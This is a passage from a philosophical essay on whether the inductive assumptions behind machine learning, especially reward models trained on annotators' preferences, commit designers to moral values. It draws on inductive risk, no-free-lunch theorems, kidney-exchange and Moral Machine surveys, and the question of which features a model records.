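The "justification argument" concerns people's reasons for preferring one criterion to another. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while Longino's includes novelty, or departure from them. Longino argued that feminists had a political reason to want novelty, because accepted theories had made gender invisible and so helped to oppress women. People who were satisfied with the status quo would likewise have a social reason to want consistency.

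Johnson finds the same pattern in engineering. An engineer may choose a model with a fixed form because it is simple, or one whose form adapts to the data because it is flexible. To explain why simplicity matters here, she will probably have to mention the program's purpose and where people will use it. If she says instead that simple models have worked well before, she is using induction to defend an inductive method, and that use of induction also needs a justification.

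Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too quick. Learning theory gives a nonpolitical reason to prefer simplicity, because a learner with a smaller hypothesis class needs fewer examples before its accuracy guarantee holds. An engineer in any society can appeal to that reason. It needs further justification, but the chain of justifications leads back to Hume's problem of induction, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald concluded. If nothing can solve that problem, moral values cannot solve it either.

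In a footnote, Johnson suggests that justification has to stop somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes designers must actively make that decision. Many probably never do. They believe that annotators will treat similar requests similarly, and they build on that belief. Still, the accuracy guarantee does not determine which rules an engineer should put in the class, and her reasons for choosing them may well include the program's purpose.

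The "constitutive argument" concerns the criteria themselves. According to Johnson, a criterion such as simplicity takes on the values of the society that applies it. For example, in 1992 the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. The original researchers had kept their theory simple by treating the male metabolism as the standard case, a kind of simplicity that suited a society that put men first.

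This mistake can also be described without ethics. The researchers falsely assumed that men and women process the drug alike, and a measurement could have corrected them. Social values may explain why nobody took the measurement, but that makes them a cause of the assumption rather than a reason for it. On Ward's distinction between the two, such causal influence is too common to show much. The example is good evidence that a factual assumption can do moral harm, but weaker evidence that the assumption was itself a moral commitment.

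### How sure is sure enough?

Johnson has another argument, which does not need the fourth premise. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data could be wrong, and the error could hurt people. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no hypothesis is completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a manufacturer should want more certainty about seat belt buckles than about trouser belt buckles.

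Johnson's example is a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program only switched on the lights in an office, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy to avoid pedestrians.

For an assistant, the same reasoning gives an exact threshold. Suppose a program estimates that a request has probability p of being one the assistant should refuse. Let H be the harm of answering a request that it should have refused, and D the harm of refusing a request that it should have answered. Answering has an expected harm of p × H, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D. Refusing therefore does less expected harm when:

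p > D / (D + H)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for refusing is 50%. If wrongly answering is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Two designers could agree that p is 30% and still disagree about whether to refuse. More data might improve the estimate of p, or show what tends to happen after each kind of error, but the designers would still have to weigh one harm against the other.

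American courts face a choice of this kind with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that, outside trivial cases, no scoring system can have equally accurate scores for both groups, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed offenders all at once, so somebody has to decide which of these three reasonable standards of fairness to give up.

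Sterkenburg suggests that adopting a fairness standard need not count as an inductive assumption. The standard can be part of the goal, and inductive assumptions come in afterwards, when a learner has to reach that goal from limited data. This distinction is helpful, but the choice of goal is still a moral one.

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject any hypothesis. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% accepts the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, which could also be mistaken. Defenders of the value-free ideal answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to dealing only in probabilities, but points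 out that most learning programs go on to classify cases and make decisions.

Preference-tuned assistants fit that description. A reward model can output a probability that annotators would choose one response over another, as Jeffrey wanted, but the assistant has to write a response.

Even the reward model's probabilities depend on how its designers count errors. In the usual training procedure, the penalty for each row is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. A probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31, whether the row is about a goldfish poem or a dangerous dose. If the model cannot fit both kinds of row well, training will favor slightly better predictions about a great many poems over better predictions about a few dangerous requests. This is defensible if the aim is only to forecast annotators' choices, because every row is one more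 choice to forecast. But designers who are building an assistant need a reason to think the tradeoff acceptable, and it is hard to give one without mentioning harm.

Sterkenburg largely sets inductive risk aside, but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of principle for values in machine learning. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the view of science as value-free seems to have lost ground in philosophy since 2000, when Heather Douglas published an influential defence of Rudner's argument. This argument shows that values bear on how much error to tolerate, but the estimate of p could still rest entirely on factual assumptions.

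### The argument from no free lunch

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) tries to reach a similar conclusion from a theorem. An earlier conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, explains why a theorem would help. People who think values are essential to science often take their examples from practical or politically loaded fields, such as social science and environmental studies, which leaves them open to objections. A theorem would apply to any subject, and to reasoners without human limitations.

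The argument has three steps:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, all hypotheses that fit the past data have the same expected error on new cases, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to favour one of them.
2. Simplicity and the other epistemic criteria then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, and it is doubtful that anyone can give a purely epistemic one.
3. Non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill the gap.

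The first step uses the version of the no-free-lunch theorem that averages uniformly over all possible problems. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems show that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. Earlier critics of the uniform average also pointed out that it is itself a strong assumption.

Another difficulty is that a uniform average depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, the chance that a cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But the faces of the same cubes have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and if we treat all areas as equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If we treat all volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, as equally likely, it is 1/8.

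The medicines example has the same problem. A uniform average over the labels "permit" and "refuse" gives refusal a probability of 1/2. If the designers split "permit" into "answer" and "answer with a warning", that probability falls to 1/3, although nothing about the annotators has changed.

Dotan therefore faces a dilemma. If no description is privileged, the uniform average assigns different probabilities to the same event, which is incoherent. If one description is right, then somebody has made an assumption about the problem, and the argument was supposed to start without any. A defender could say that values pick out the right description, but would have to argue for that claim, because a designer might choose a description simply because she thinks it accurate.

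Sterkenburg points out that Dotan does not need the uniform average, because the version of the theorem on which every learner fails at some task is enough to show that the data need supplementing. This repairs the first step but reduces it to the underdetermination that everyone already accepts, which makes the later steps harder to defend. A designer may choose a set of rules because she believes they will be accurate for this problem, perhaps after seeing how annotators judged similar requests. She is then aiming for accuracy, even though she cannot prove from the current labels that she is right.

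A moral value also seems unable to replace an inductive assumption in predicting what annotators would permit. Wanting clinicians to get answers is no reason to expect that annotators would permit their requests, and a prediction based on that desire would be wishful thinking.

Sikorski and Liu offer the Robot Scientist as an example of inference without moral values. This system, which King and others described in 2004, proposes hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and interprets the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values play a part in how it constructs and tests hypotheses. A follower of Rudner would ask who decided how much evidence is enough for the robot, and why. Even so, the example makes it more plausible that the assumptions in a piece of reasoning can be factual, if we separate them from decisions about what to study and what to do with the answer.

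### Factual motives and practical choices

Even if the general arguments fall short, Sterkenburg thinks that something other than fact goes into the design of a learner, based on how engineers build one. The main example is the 1989 network that read handwritten digits. Its designers gave it an architecture suited to images because they believed, for instance, that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. This belief about images gave them a factual motive for the network's inductive bias.

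The designers made other choices for different reasons. They cared about how many digits the network misread, but their training procedure needed a measure that changes smoothly as the network's settings change, which a count of errors does not. They used the mean squared error instead. They also had to pick random starting values for the network's connections. Facts about handwriting did not force either choice.

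Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who turns a theory of learning into a working program must make judgements of this kind, but leaves open whether practical considerations belong in the same category as ethical and social values. The distinction matters here because "this error measure is easier to compute" is a practical consideration, not a normative commitment.

The choice of data, however, can raise a moral question once the network is put to use. The digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the designers noted that the network failed on some styles of writing that its training set lacked. In a research demonstration, that is a gap in coverage. If a postal service used the network, letters from people who wrote in those styles would be more likely to go astray, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Sterkenburg acknowledges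 that the analysis leaves out clearly ethical values because it concentrates on the learning algorithm, and that choices about the algorithm may not be separable from choices about the data and the use.

This middle position seems to fit the evidence best. Designers can choose an inductive assumption for factual, practical or moral reasons, and a learner's need for some assumption does not show which reasons they had. However, all these examples concern learners with plainly factual targets, such as which digit is written on an envelope. Annotators who judge an assistant's responses are often making moral judgements, and this might change the answer.

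### Treating two requests as alike

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) thinks that an inductive assumption does commit designers to a moral view. He accepts that they can justify a learner relative to local assumptions, without solving the whole problem of induction. But if the learner's task is moral behaviour, somebody must first define good performance, and the assumptions that make learning possible need a moral justification. Stenseke doubts that such a system can produce new moral insight, since its makers have to supply much of the answer in advance. In support, he quotes Popper, who wrote in 1962 that the builders of an induction machine must decide "what things are to be taken as similar or equal".

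The table in the medicines example records only three features of each request. Suppose two people ask how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a small child. One is a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets, and the other has spent the conversation complaining about a neighbour's child. Neither claims to be a clinician or names anyone, so the two requests match on every recorded feature, and every rule in the hypothesis class gives them the same answer.

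Anyone who holds that this answer is right for both people must also hold that nothing outside the table matters enough morally to change it. In this case that means an emergency makes no difference, which is a moral claim, and a bad one. The designers could more modestly admit that emergencies matter but argue that the program cannot detect them, or that they are too rare to justify a more complicated system. These are better defences, but they also need a moral premise about how many worried parents it is acceptable to fail to keep the system simple.

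The designers can also avoid moral claims by replying that the model predicts only what annotators would say. The assumption behind the table is then that unrecorded facts rarely change annotators' verdicts, which the designers can test. Suppose they show annotators the full text of 100 requests that share these recorded features. The annotators refuse 95 and permit five, which come from parents in an emergency. The rule "refuse" is then 95% accurate, and the designers can say exactly which requests it gets wrong. An anthropologist who thought the annotators' morals were appalling could make the same forecast from the same assumption.

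This is a good but limited answer to Stenseke. If the goal is to predict what people would say, the designers' assumptions about which cases are similar can be hypotheses about those people. The assumptions need a moral justification only if the goal is to identify right conduct.

### Following the forecast

However, designers also collect preference data to shape how the assistant behaves. If the assistant follows the rule in the example, it refuses all 100 requests, including the five from parents whose children may be in danger. The rule still predicts annotators' verdicts with 95% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the assistant is behaving well.

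The best prediction and the best policy can differ even when the annotators make no mistakes. Suppose they judged all 100 requests correctly, so that a new request with the same recorded features has a 95% chance of being one the assistant should refuse. By the formula from the argument about inductive risk, refusing is better only if 0.95 is greater than D / (D + H). If failing a parent in an emergency is more than nineteen times as bad as answering one of the other requests, the assistant should answer all requests with these features, even though annotators would label most of them "refuse".

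*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* offers a general reason for this. Following the philosopher Wendy Parker, it argues that we can judge a model only as adequate or inadequate for some purpose, not as good or bad in the abstract. A medical program may be accurate on every dataset and still do harm in a hospital where doctors trust it too much or too little. By the same reasoning, evidence that a reward model predicts annotators' preferences well does not establish that it is fit to guide an assistant.

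In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) state Gabriel's objection in logical terms. They say that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" is invalid, and so is "annotators would refuse this request, therefore the assistant ought to refuse it". Both need a premise that connects the observation to the conclusion.

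*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered one candidate premise, that "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues discuss a similar premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people are observed to have, and reject it outright. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users how to hold a conversation and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks, so Microsoft shut it down.

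Designers can avoid such results by choosing whose behavior a machine learns from. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people instead. A designer who chooses a street where people are polite has applied an ethical principle, and the wheelchair's behavior depends on that principle as well as on the pedestrians.

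Responses to the Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving self-driving cars, can serve two purposes. The site collected more than 30 million responses from over 180 countries about whom a car should save. Kim and colleagues see nothing wrong with using them to summarise what people in different cultures prefer. The difficulty arises if someone uses them to decide what cars should do. A culture might value members of a minority less, and cars that followed its preferences would be less likely to save them. The scenarios left out race, which prevents this, but Kim and colleagues reply that leaving it out is then an ethical choice. The omission makes the cars less prejudiced but the summary less complete. Most people would accept that trade-off for a car, but a researcher measuring prejudice would not.

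Johnson makes the related point that a program that relies on the patterns of an unjust society will tend to reproduce them, while one that abandons those patterns will predict that society less accurately. Whoever uses the program therefore has to decide which patterns to keep. Designers face the same choice when they train a reward model on a prejudiced pool of annotators. The choice matters more as the model improves, because the more accurately it predicts prejudiced verdicts, the more prejudiced its guidance becomes.

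These arguments show that designers cannot derive how an assistant should behave from annotators' judgements without a moral premise. They do not show that every such premise is as bad as the one Kim and colleagues reject. Designers might hold that the assistant ought to follow its annotators on questions where decent and informed people disagree, unless doing so would violate somebody's rights. The cases of slavery and petty cheating do not count against this premise. But it is still a moral premise, and designers would need to defend it, including by explaining which people are decent and which rights count.

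The appeal to a factual target justifies only the assumptions used to make the forecast. A designer who expects annotators to exempt clinicians has a factual reason for her hypothesis class, and that reason still holds when the model is deployed. But she needs a further reason to use the forecast to decide who gets an answer.

In practice, how a model will be used can also influence its designer's inductive assumptions. Suppose no annotator has judged a clinician's request about a dangerous dose, and a rule that exempts clinicians seems slightly more likely to match annotators' verdicts than a stricter rule. A designer who only wants to predict those verdicts should choose the exemption, but one who is about to release an assistant might choose the stricter rule because she thinks a wrong answer would be much worse than a wrong refusal. She would then have a moral motive for her inductive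 bias, and could not defend it as her best guess about annotators.

### What the strong claim still needs

The weak claim is well supported for preference datasets, mainly because of how the data is used. To justify tuning an assistant on people's judgements, designers need a premise about why it should follow those people and a view about which mistakes are tolerable. Underdetermination and the no-free-lunch theorems add little support, because they show only that designers must assume something, and that assumption could be a belief about annotators rather than a moral view.

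Neither requirement leads directly to the strong claim, because people with different moral theories can often accept the same premise. Someone might want an assistant to follow its annotators because people deserve a say in the technology that affects them. A utilitarian might want the same because it seems likely to make people happier. Both could approve the same dataset, so approving it does not commit the designers to either theory.

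Error thresholds come closer to being moral commitments. If designers refuse requests whenever p exceeds 10%, and defend this by weighing expected harms, they are committed to treating a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. People who think the two errors are equally bad could not defend the threshold this way. But the threshold covers only one kind of request, and designers could defend it on other grounds. For example, they might argue that an assistant has a stricter duty to avoid helping with harm than to provide help, without assigning any ratio.

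To establish the strong claim, a critic therefore needs a design choice that people with rival moral views would have to reject. Popper's remark about similarity suggests looking at how designers choose which facts to record about a case. That choice determines which cases their model can distinguish, and people with different moral views disagree about which facts matter.

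## What is decided when designers list the features of a case?

A few years before companies released AI assistants to the public, researchers were collecting people's moral judgements to guide machines. They asked about kidney patients and car accidents, and described each case with a short list of features set in advance. An assistant reads free text, which has no such list, but in these older datasets anyone can see which facts the designers recorded and which they left out.

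### Ranking kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who wants to donate one but has an incompatible blood type. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using the public's moral judgements to break these ties.

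Researchers first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and set aside those that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share in favour |
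|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Health behaviour (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| General health | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | 100% |

All eight categories had more supporters than opponents. Freedman and colleagues kept the top three because the number of mentions fell sharply after the third. They had also given age as an example in the question, which they say probably inflated its count. The list would have been different under another rule. Ranking the same answers by the share in favour, for instance, would have put attitude (a patient's mental preparation for surgery) first and general health below expected future. Six answers are a weak basis for including attitude, but the researchers, not the people they surveyed,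 chose the cut-off.

The researchers then reduced each remaining category to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, giving 8,092 judgements. Freedman and colleagues fitted an equivalent form of the Bradley-Terry formula, where the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), and fixed the top score at 1.

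| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By these scores, a 30-year-old heavy drinker has about a 60% chance of being chosen over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if both are otherwise healthy (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 0.60).

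The researchers tested the scores in 20 simulations of an exchange over five years. The ordinary algorithm and the one with scores both found a match for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all profiles alike, but the one with scores matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the results. The order of the profiles therefore mattered much more than the exact scores, and adding or removing a feature can change that order.

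Freedman and colleagues describe their method as a compromise between programming a moral theory into a machine and letting it learn from cases alone. They acknowledge that it "introduces some minimal theory in the form of morally relevant features". The theory is minimal in that it takes no position on how much each feature should count, but the choice of features still affects the scores. Eighteen people had wanted dependents to count and only five had objected, yet two 30-year-olds with the same drinking habits and health get the same score even if one is raising three children. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, patients, donors and policymakers.

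### Deleting a column

Listing or omitting a single feature can change which patient scores higher. Suppose annotators' choices imply that being 70 rather than 30 lowers a patient's score by 1.0 point and heavy drinking lowers it by 1.5. Ann, who is 70 and rarely drank, then scores higher than Ben, who is 30 and drank heavily. If the designers had left out drinking and the weight on age had stayed the same, Ben would have scored higher.

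| | Ann's score | Ben's score | Who ranks higher | Predicted share choosing that patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drinking column | −1.0 | −1.5 | Ann | 62% |
| Without it | −1.0 | 0 | Ben | 73% |

The order reversed because the designers deleted a column. Everyone's views about age and drinking stayed the same, and so did the facts about Ann and Ben.

The example keeps the weight on age fixed. In practice, designers who drop a column estimate the other weights again, and the weight on a correlated feature can then include the missing feature's effect. Suppose 70% of the older patients in the data drank heavily, but only 10% of the younger ones did. The average score is −1.0 − (0.7 × 1.5) = −2.05 for older patients and −(0.1 × 1.5) = −0.15 for younger ones. A model that fits these averages using only age gives it a weight of 1.9. Ann, who rarely drank, now loses an extra 0.9 points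 because of how much other people her age drank. If the two percentages were swapped, the weight on age would shrink to 0.1, and age would hardly seem to matter. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to individual choices would give somewhat different numbers, but the weight on age would move in the same direction.

In the kidney survey, every combination of features appeared equally often, so the weight on age could not have included the effect of drinking in this way. But annotators can also assume a correlation that isn't in the cases. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and eight used age as a stand-in for the years of life a patient would gain. If a table lists age but not life expectancy, these people's views on life expectancy will show up as a weight on age. An unusually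 fit 70-year-old would lose out, even if none of them had anything against old people. The kidney survey had dropped "expected future", the category that included life expectancy, so its low scores for 70-year-olds may partly reflect views on life expectancy.

Predictions get worse when no recorded feature can stand in for a missing one. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people whose choices depended on features missing from the learner's data. The more features the researchers hid, the less accurately the learner predicted those choices.

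### The Moral Machine and equal treatment

The Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars that Kim and colleagues used as an example, collected far more judgements. Visitors see a car about to crash and choose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

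"The Moral Machine Experiment" varied nine attributes of hypothetical car accidents. Six described the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three described the situation: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The experiment's website drew most of its accidents from about 26 million possible combinations.

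The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over all other attributes, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but clear. The strength of these preferences varied between countries. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America. Visitors chose to take part, so Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what any society wants.

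In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this rule clashes with the public's strong preference for sparing children, though they do not think policymakers must follow the public. An engineer who obeyed the German rule would delete the age column from the data, and the preference for sparing children could then have no effect, however many people shared it.

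Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubted that people wanted cars to use personal features. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and the UK. About half faced a forced choice, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% of them took it. In a follow-up, they reworded this option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even then, 92.6% wanted it to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

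The Moral Machine team raised several objections in a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article. One was that a visitor who thought gender irrelevant could have decided every case on other grounds, such as by always letting the car stay on course. If everyone had done so, the estimated weight on gender would have been zero. This is a fair point about the website, but Bigman and Gray's forced choice offered no other attribute to go by. The team also noted that every option except equal treatment had used the word "kill". When the options were reworded, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

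After making their choices, 585,531 visitors also adjusted sliders to show the team how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Visitors still favoured the young, but for gender, fitness and social status the most common answer was to treat people equally. For status, this contradicted their own choices, which had favoured executives over homeless people. Each slider started at a rough estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have pulled the results towards those answers.

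The two teams' evidence conflicts on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment. It agrees much better on gender and status. Many people favour one group when shown a feature but do not want a machine to use that feature, so a weight estimated from their choices is a poor guide to the policy they would approve. Bigman and Gray imagine that the website had made visitors choose between black and white people. The results might have revealed racial bias, but they would not have shown that the visitors wanted racist cars.

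### Asking the public which features matter

Designers can reply that they need not write the list themselves. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) expand the kidney study's approach into a longer procedure. They say that starting from features other people consider relevant avoids imposing their own assumptions. The public contributes a good deal to this procedure, but the designers still make decisions at every step.

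| Step | What the public contributes | What the designers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gather features | Suggestions for what should and should not count | Whom to ask, and in what words |
| Edit the list | Nothing | Which answers to merge or clarify, and which features to add |
| Test the list | Agreement, objections and further suggestions | How much agreement is enough |
| Set up conflicts | Choices between patients, or a vote to flip a coin | Which features to set against each other, and at what values |
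| Analyse the choices | Nothing further | Which kind of model to fit, and which errors to correct |

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that editing requires assumptions and can introduce bias, which the testing step is meant to catch. People who see the edited list can object to a clumsy merger or a missing item. This improves on the kidney study, where nobody outside the team reviewed the decision to stop at three features. The coin flip also helps, because it lets people say that a difference between two patients should not determine the choice.

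Testing sorts the features into those people consider relevant, those they consider irrelevant and those they disagree about. In early surveys, the great majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, and almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and likelihood of success should. A designer who follows these answers imposes very little. But respondents disagreed about dependents, criminal records and mental health, and the procedure does not settle whether a disputed feature belongs in the table. A designer who leaves dependents out sides with the people who think they should not count, while one who includes them lets the other side's judgements affect the ranking.

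Removing a feature that everyone rejects may not remove its influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that postcodes correlate with race and wealth, so a model without a race column can still disadvantage patients of one race. They propose comparing the chances of otherwise similar black and white patients and correcting any gap. This requires someone to record patients' race, even though the model that ranks them doesn't use it.

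A survey can also cover only a limited number of features. Three yes/no features gave 28 pairs of profiles. Keeping all eight categories from the kidney survey, with two values each, would have given 256 profiles and 32,640 pairs. Designers can ask about a sample of the pairs, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest, but then they have to choose the sample.

The procedure also leaves open why public opinion should decide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that no survey can show which features ought to matter. They aim to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial, to help doctors who would still make the decision themselves. Even this modest aim requires somebody to judge which influences on people's answers count as bias.

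### Do people have steady preferences to report?

All of this assumes that people would give much the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions about who should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be analysed. They gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three cases that divided people. Only five of them gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

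Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. An 86% consistency rate is far above chance, so people do have preferences to measure. But a single round of questions is least reliable in disputed cases, where a model's ranking matters most.

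Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person, fitted to answers from different days, agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, not much more than the figure of about 73% for models of two different people. Changes of mind don't explain all of the disagreement between models of the same person, because models fitted to an artificial participant who never wavered agreed on only 89%.

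In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion as they talked, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Some said more information about the patients might change their decision. Their answers therefore depended partly on the features the researchers had chosen to show them, so a survey cannot simply record a preference that exists independently of those features.

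### Letting a feature count and ruling it out

Designers decide more when they exclude a feature than when they include one, because an excluded feature cannot count, while an included one can still be ignored. A learner whose table has a drinking column can still learn any rule that ignores drinking, by giving it a weight of zero. Someone who thinks drinking irrelevant can therefore accept the column and hope that annotators ignore it. Someone who thinks drinking matters has no such option if the column is missing, because annotators' answers cannot then make it count, except by accident through a correlated feature.

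However, including a feature is not completely neutral. Most people would object to a race column even though its weight might turn out to be zero, because they think annotators' views on race should not affect who gets a kidney. A feature can also receive a weight that few people would endorse as a policy, as Bigman and Gray found with gender.

The form of a feature matters too. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other uneven scales. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and some gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years. A column that adds the same amount for each dependent or each year of waiting can't represent their views, even though the table includes the feature they care about.

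Designers can defend leaving out a fact on practical grounds, such as unreliable records, without denying that it matters, as with the parents' emergencies missing from the medicines table. But if they delete the drinking column and say that the resulting ranking is the right one, they are committed to the view that past drinking should make no difference to who gets a kidney.

Some moral views are incompatible with that position. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed had two kinds of reason for considering a patient's habits. One was that habits help predict whether the patient will look after the new kidney. A consequentialist who thinks this way could do without the column if other records predicted the outcome equally well. The other was that patients who ignored warnings are partly responsible for their illness. People who hold that responsibility matters in itself would have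 to reject the ranking, however well it predicted outcomes. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) make the same point about moral theories, which can imply different actions in the same case because different considerations are important in each.

The strong claim depends on design choices like excluding drinking, which people with a rival moral view cannot accept. But designers who exclude drinking take a side only on drinking, without adopting utilitarianism or egalitarianism. A utilitarian who believes that drinking before diagnosis has no effect on the transplant could approve of the ranking, and so could an egalitarian who thinks that doctors should never ration care by blame.

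Designers also exclude countless other features, since no table can record everything about a patient. Most of these exclusions are harmless, such as leaving out the colour of a patient's shirt, an example from Freedman and colleagues. An exclusion becomes a contested moral position when some of the people affected think the feature should count, as many of those surveyed thought dependents should.

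## Do feature choices remain when a model reads raw text?

Designers of AI assistants can reply that they never draw up a list of features. The kidney researchers had to decide whether to include drinking as a feature, but a reward model processes the whole prompt and each full response. Nobody has to decide in advance whether sarcasm or a mention of a sick child matters, because the model can learn from anything in the text that annotators care about.

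In the medicines example, a table of three features could not distinguish between a parent whose toddler had swallowed some tablets and someone complaining about a neighbour's child. In raw text the two conversations differ in almost every line, so a reward model could learn to treat them differently even if its designers had never thought about emergencies. The best case so far for the strong claim depended on designers excluding a fact that matters on some moral views, and raw text seems to exclude nothing.

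People still choose where the candidate responses come from and which language model to turn into a reward model, even though, as the objection says, nobody writes the columns. Training can also pick up patterns that nobody wanted. Any of these could determine which features count, as the list of columns did for kidney patients.

### What a pair of responses can reveal

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, and candour has weight w. Only the difference between two responses' scores matters, and candour contributes w × (candour of A − candour of B) to that difference. If the two responses in every pair are equally candid, this contribution is always zero. The annotators' choices then fit equally well whether w is 5, 0 or −5, however many annotators there are. Real reward models are not simple sums, but preference data still provides no direct evidence about a property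 that never differs within a pair.

A *measurable preference* is one that a dataset could reveal, because the candidate responses differ in the relevant feature. An *expressed preference* is one that the annotators' choices actually show. The distinction comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who built a method for finding both kinds without deciding beforehand which features to look for. It has four steps:

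1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ, though no person could read it.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild this difference from a few ingredients. It has 32 ingredients per dataset and uses about four for each pair, which pushes each ingredient towards one recognisable contrast. A plus or minus sign shows which response has more of it.
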